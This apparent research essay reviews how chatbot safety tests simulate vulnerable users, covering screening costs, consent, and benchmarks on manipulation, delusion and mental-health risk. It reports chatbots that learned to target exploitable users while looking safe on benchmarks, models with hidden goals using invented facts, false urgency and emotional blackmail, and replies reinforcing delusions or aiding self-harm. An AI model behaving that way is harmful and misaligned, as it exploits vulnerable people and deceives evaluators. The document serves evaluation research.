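Researchers can reduce the cost by first sending a short questionnaire to a large panel. They could then interview everyone who seems to fit the profile, along with a random comparison group.

Suppose 0.1 per cent of adults have the profile, and researchers pay 50,000 people $1 each to answer a few screening questions. The questions identify 90 per cent of those who have the profile and wrongly select 1 per cent of those who don't. They would therefore select 45 of the 50 people with the profile and about 500 without it. Interviewing all 545 would cost about $49,000, for a total of $99,000. That is close to what Park and colleagues paid their participants, and far below the $4.5 million for random interviews.

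Only 8 per cent of the people selected would have the profile, because even a small error rate produces many false positives when the profile is rare. The others could still be useful if they share some of its traits. For example, they could help to show whether isolation makes people susceptible only when combined with bereavement.

Researchers could also recruit people with rare profiles through clinics, bereavement groups and organisations that help fraud victims. This would be cheaper, but it would reach people who have already asked for help, and those who have told nobody may be at greater risk.

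Researchers need to weight the results of an oversampled study before using them to estimate harm in the population. Suppose a chatbot harms 40 per cent of people with the profile and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If 0.1 per cent of users have the profile, the overall rate of harm is 0.14 per cent. In a study with 50 such people and 1,050 others, the unweighted rate would be 1.9 per cent, about 14 times too high. The correct weights depend on how common the profile is among real users. AI companies are best placed to measure that, though they may have to ask users directly about profiles more specific than OpenAI's three categories.

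### Consent and privacy

The people whose interviews would be most useful are also the people the interviews could harm most. Park and colleagues' script includes questions about debts, depression, drinking, drug use and arrests. The AI interviewer's published instructions included a rule against pressing anyone who explicitly refused to answer for privacy reasons, but nothing about what to do if someone revealed a plan to harm themselves. A study that seeks out people in crisis would need a trained person ready to step in.

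Meaningful consent is also harder to obtain. A person in a manic episode may agree to something they would later regret, and a $90 payment is harder to refuse for someone who cannot pay a bill. Researchers could wait to interview people until they have recovered and can better judge the risks. But an agent built from that interview would represent someone looking back on a crisis, and might resist a chatbot that would have persuaded the same person during it.

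Removing names does little to protect someone with a rare profile. Marian's son would probably recognise her in a profile of a 67-year-old retired bookkeeper whose late husband managed all the money, and he would then learn how much she lost. Park and colleagues told participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that future models might infer more from their interviews than current ones can. They spent over six months working out the consent procedure with their university's ethics board. For 25 years after the study ends, participants can ask the researchers to delete their data.

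Participants agreed to simulations of how they might behave in specific situations, for academic research only. That consent may not cover an AI company's use of their interviews in its own safety tests. Testing manipulation on someone's digital twin also goes further than predicting their survey answers, because the aim is to find out what would manipulate them. If the simulation is accurate, a fraudster who obtained it could rehearse a call to Marian until it succeeded. Participants in a study of susceptibility should know about this risk before they agree, and the researchers should restrict access to the agents as tightly as to the transcripts.

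Constructed profiles avoid the privacy problem because they don't describe any real person. For a profile found in one adult in a thousand, they may also be the only option most evaluators can afford.

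## Simulated vulnerable users in chatbot safety tests

Evaluators rarely interview the vulnerable people they want to protect. Most write profiles of these people or have a language model write them, some draw on news reports and court papers, and a few replay conversations that preceded real harm. Methods that rely less on evidence from real people tend to cover a wider range of situations.

The concern that a chatbot might single out a vulnerable minority dates from a 2024 training experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot learned to target exploitable users even when their descriptions did not say they were gullible. When 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Adding ordinary safety examples to the training barely reduced the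 harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations but made the chatbot look safer on the benchmarks.

Williams and colleagues did not include real users in their study, but they cite another team's user study that found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks. Later studies have tested existing chatbots instead of training new ones. They confirm that some chatbots behave worse with vulnerable users than with other users in otherwise similar conversations, but they can't show whether training on user feedback is the cause.

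### Weaknesses invented by a language model

The simulated users in *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of manipulation, have the weakest connection to real people. The researchers wrote a few scenarios by hand, had Gemini 3.1 Pro generate many more, and kept 1,000 after screening. Each scenario gives the user a personality, some psychological weaknesses and a dilemma about a subject such as relationships, shopping or life plans. In one, which resembles Marian's situation, a person about to retire, who knows little about finance and cannot accept any loss, has to choose between bank deposits and investments that pay more but might lose money.

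GPT-4o played the user in 13,000 four-turn conversations with 13 models. The model under test received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o also judged the conversations, scoring each of 15 manipulative tactics, such as inventing facts, creating false urgency and emotional blackmail, from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest average totals, each above 30 out of 150.

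The design is good for finding out which tactics a model uses when it has a hidden goal and knows a user's weak points. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points when Yue and colleagues told it to respect the user's autonomy, and rose by 0.70 when they told it to pursue a particular outcome. The same instructions barely changed how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4.

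But the benchmark does not measure how easily real people would give in, because the researchers set the simulated user's susceptibility in the prompt, as a 30 to 60 per cent chance of wavering whenever the chatbot targeted a weakness. If GPT-4o followed that instruction literally and the chatbot targeted a weakness four times, between 76 and 97 per cent of simulated users would waver at least once, whatever their profiles.

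Manipulation and user resistance were negatively correlated (−0.89) across models and subjects. This is weak evidence of an effect because the same judge scored both from the same transcripts. Fourteen trained annotators also scored 1,680 conversations, and their manipulation ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.46 after adjusting for how each annotator used the scale. Yue and colleagues do not describe the annotators as clinicians, and they did not compare the simulated users with real people.

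### Profiles written by psychiatrists

The 30 constructed profiles in SIM-VAIL, the test that Weilnhammer and colleagues developed, have a firmer clinical basis. The five vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The user may want the chatbot to:

- confirm a distorted belief;
- approve or help with a risky action;
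- give reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something frightening;
- become the user's main emotional support;
- agree that the symptoms are nothing to worry about;
- treat suffering or an extreme mental state as admirable.

For example, a simulated user with depression who seeks emotional support feels very alone and gradually treats the chatbot as the only one who listens. The instructions forbid simulated users from directly asking for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime, so a chatbot can't pass just by refusing an obviously dangerous request.

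Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users for up to ten turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Scores also depended on the combination of vulnerability and aim. For users with obsessive-compulsive disorder, they were higher when the user sought dependence or help with a risky action. Scores rose as conversations went on, and were lower for psychologically healthy control users with the same six aims.

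Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score of the nine chatbots, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, Weilnhammer and colleagues tested it again with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its score rose to 1.9, still below the other chatbots' original scores. They did not retest the other chatbots, whose scores might also have changed, so the ranking could depend partly on which model plays the user.

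Twenty-seven doctors in the UK and the US checked a sample of 375 exchanges. They rated the simulated users' messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called 1 per cent clearly artificial. The correlation between their ratings of the chatbots and the automated judge's was 0.49, slightly higher than the correlation between two doctors' ratings (0.41).

This check is useful, but the doctors saw one message and one reply at a time, so they could not judge whether a whole conversation developed realistically. Only ten gave a specialty, and none named psychiatry. The doctors also judged whether a real person might plausibly write such a message, which is an easier standard to meet than matching what a particular patient would write.

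Other tests have also relied on professional judgement. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians described teenagers' circumstances, available support and reasons for turning to a chatbot. A simulated teenager then adapted its messages to the chatbot's replies for up to 20 exchanges, so researchers could compare accepting an offer of help with declining one. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine people with experience or knowledge of treating substance use disorder rated the simulated patients' realism above the midpoint of the scale.

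*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion chatbots through their public interfaces, using simulated users in a suicidal crisis. Mental health practitioners had reviewed the personas. SIM-VAIL connected directly to the underlying models, so it could not measure the effect of an app's instructions, safeguards or memory of the user.

Privacy partly explains why so few studies compare simulated patients with real ones. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) notes that researchers often can't access real patient conversations, and compares its virtual patients with human actors instead.

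### Personas built from published cases

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) draws on 40 published sources, including journalism, court filings and clinical case reports, about people whose delusions developed or grew stronger while they used chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 recombined details from these sources into 30 personas that don't correspond to any one person. Each persona falls in love with the chatbot, believes it is conscious or godlike, or believes in a spiritual mission. One is a 22-year-old barista who recently went through a breakup and has stopped eating proper meals. She believes she doesn't need food because the chatbot fills her up emotionally.

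Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, played each persona both with and without the delusion. In the 16-turn conversations, the user's distress increased on a fixed schedule until the last four turns, when thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others emerged. Both versions had the same opening turns and followed the same schedule, so the comparison estimates the effect of the delusion itself. Aquilina and colleagues generated 4,200 conversations with six chatbots.

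When the user was delusional, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of replies, compared with 41 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 53 to 61 per cent for three smaller open-weight models. When the user was not delusional, the figure was below 6 per cent for every chatbot. In the dangerous final phase, OLMo-3-7B, one of the smaller models, directed the user towards help at least once in 66 per cent of conversations without a delusion and 22 per cent of those with one.

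The smaller models usually recognised that the user was distressed but failed to respond appropriately. Prompting them to assess the user's distress before replying did not stop them from supporting delusions, but prompting them to check for delusional beliefs and then plan a suitable reply reduced the problem. Constructed users are useful for comparisons like this because an evaluator can test each version of a safeguard with the same starting profile.

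The published cases show that these combinations of circumstances can occur, but not how often. Journalists and lawyers are more likely to take up the worst cases, and the sources contain little information about people who had similar conversations without being harmed. The simulation also compresses events. A man in one of the lawsuits allegedly sent more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours, far more than a 16-turn conversation can represent.

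A co-author with doctoral training in clinical psychology found the personas plausible. Two raters with clinical psychology training then assessed a sample of the simulated users' messages without reference to the intended labels. Their chance-corrected agreement with those labels was 0.81 for distress level and 0.57 for the presence of a delusion. The ratings show that the messages usually conveyed what the researchers intended, but not that delusional people write this way. Aquilina and colleagues call the messages stylised compared with real chat logs.

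As in *CogManip*, the prompt partly determines the user's responses in advance. The delusional user must react to validation with excitement or deeper conviction and must never dispute what the chatbot says about itself. The user's distress also increases however well the chatbot responds. The test can therefore show that a chatbot validates a delusion, but not whether the validation would make a real person worse or whether a better reply would help.

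*SimAI* (2026) instead uses data from published clinical case reports to build simulated patients from psychological network models, which represent how symptoms affect one another. The paper acknowledges that the simulator may miss the variety of real psychiatric conditions, and that its safety findings hold only if the simulator is valid.

### Real conversations replayed

An evaluator can avoid simulating the user by replaying what a real person wrote. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm, including delusional thinking, linked to their chatbot use. They selected 589 conversation histories of up to 20 messages each. The model under test reads a real history up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. A judge scores that reply, but the next test still uses the original history, including the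 original chatbot's replies.

The judge, GPT-5.1, looks for 16 kinds of behaviour. The table gives the share of scored replies that showed three broad types.

| Source of the replies | Reinforces delusions | Builds a personal relationship | Helps with self-harm or violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
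| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Below 1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

These percentages do not show how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers chose histories that contained the harmful behaviour. This selection also explains part of the gap between the original chatbots, most of which were GPT-4o, and GPT-4o when tested again. A model that behaves badly only some of the time will look worse in conversations chosen for its bad behaviour than in a new test. The original chatbots may also have had system instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the test could not reproduce.

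Researchers can use real conversation histories to test the effect of a long relationship with a chatbot. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. A constructed user in a four-turn or ten-turn test would not provide such a history. The researchers argue that it may be hard to simulate conversations this specific to one person's circumstances.

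A user whose real messages are replayed can't react to the new model. Suppose Marian's original chatbot praised an annuity and she asked how to buy it. If a newer chatbot advised her to talk to her son first, the replay would discard that advice and continue with her question about buying. The method measures what a chatbot does at a dangerous moment, but not whether a better chatbot would have prevented that moment or changed what she did next. The old chatbot's replies may also lead the new one to behave in ways it never would have on its own.

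Eighteen people are also too few to represent everyone whom a chatbot might harm. Each contributed between 3 and 99 of the selected histories, though leaving out any one person did not change the direction of the main comparisons between models. All participants had recognised the harm and were willing to share their conversations, so the sample excludes people who have not noticed that a chatbot is harming them.

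### Coverage and realism

Weilnhammer and colleagues explain that they built their profiles to put chatbots under pressure in many clinically relevant situations, not to mirror how varied real patients are. On this view, an evaluator needs to cover situations where a chatbot might fail, including some that a representative sample might miss, such as a person with mania asking for approval of a reckless plan.

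This defence is strong when the claim is only that a failure can happen. If a chatbot endorses a paranoid belief after a message a real person could have sent, the failure is real whether or not the rest of the profile is accurate. Williams and colleagues defend their simulated gullible users on similar grounds.

An unrealistic simulated user may draw unrealistic behaviour from the chatbot. In one experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations in which the chatbot had given a seriously concerning reply and rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer, while keeping the same character and situation. The chatbot's new reply was reliably less concerning. If a simulated user instructed to provoke failures presses harder than real people do, the test will exaggerate how often the chatbot fails.

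Simulated patients can also report more symptoms than real people with the same overall score. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared patients simulated by 17 models with real people who had the same total scores on psychiatric questionnaires. One of these, the PHQ-9, asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, with answers scored from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". At higher totals, the simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99 per cent of the time, compared with 47 to 62 per cent for real people with the same totals. The simulated patients had nearly every symptom to a moderate degree, whereas real patients often lack some symptoms and have others severely.

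This uniformity can hide a fault in the system under test. *The Average Patient* had an AI agent interview simulated patients and identify their symptoms. Patients prompted with only a severity level had almost all of the eight symptoms, so an agent that always reported every symptom would have looked nearly perfect. When the patients had symptom profiles from real people, 18.8 per cent of the symptoms were absent. Such an agent would then have been right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 96 to 98 per cent for the agent tested.

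Simulated patients can also show the wrong severity of depression. When told that they were mildly depressed, the models had a median score of 12, although mild depression on this scale is 5 to 9. An evaluator testing how a chatbot treats mildly depressed people would therefore be testing it on more severely depressed ones.

More runs of the same profiles do not solve the problem. *The Average Patient* expresses the limit in terms of entropy, H, a measure of how varied something is, in bits:

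H(all answers) ≤ H(persona) + sum of H(each answer, given the persona)

One bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities, so a persona that names one of four severity levels carries at most 2 bits of information. Each of SIM-VAIL's 30 profiles carries at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Any further variety in the answers must come from randomness or, in a conversation, from the chatbot's replies, which don't add facts about the person.

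Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor". The phrase is reasonable if it means the test found some kinds of failure and probably missed others, but misleading if it means real users encounter failures at least as often as the simulated ones did, because real users aren't trying to make the chatbot fail. The measured rate could be above or below the real one, even before considering how common vulnerable users are or how much a harmful reply would influence them.

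### Validation against real people

None of the tests above uses an agent built from a long interview with a vulnerable person, so they provide no evidence that such an agent is accurate. *The Average Patient* comes closest to checking simulated vulnerable people against real ones, but it uses questionnaires instead of interviews.

Its results suggest that information about real individuals helps simulated users reflect the variety among real people. When the models received a real person's answers to the nine PHQ-9 questions as private background, their interviews recovered between half and two-thirds of the variety in the original profiles. Changing the prompt, adding an invented biography or using a larger model helped less. Profiles drawn from a statistical model of real answers recovered a similar amount, so they could be useful when privacy prevents evaluators from using individual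 records.

Human imitators may also be more realistic than language models in how often they deny symptoms. In one dataset, 39 uninjured students pretended to have been injured to gain money. They denied having a symptom 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores, while models playing injured students did so at most 37% as often. The comparison is small and covers only post-traumatic symptoms, but it suggests that trained actors could be a useful check on simulated users.

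A simulated user may have a realistic pattern of symptoms without being realistically susceptible to a chatbot's influence. Two people with identical answers about sleep, mood and concentration may react differently when a chatbot encourages them to stop taking their medication. Park and colleagues tested their interview-based agents on a general sample that probably included few people in crisis, so their results can't establish whether such agents would react as vulnerable people do.

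Researchers could use chat logs like those in *DelusionEval* for a more direct test. They could interview people who have recovered, build an agent from each interview, and give it the person's real conversation up to a certain point. They could then check whether the agent's next message is closer to what the person wrote than the message from a constructed profile with the same diagnosis. The interview would have to leave out the conversation, or the agent could repeat what the person remembered of it. Even a close match would show only that the agent writes like the person, because researchers cannot tell from the logs what that person would have believed or done if the chatbot had replied differently.
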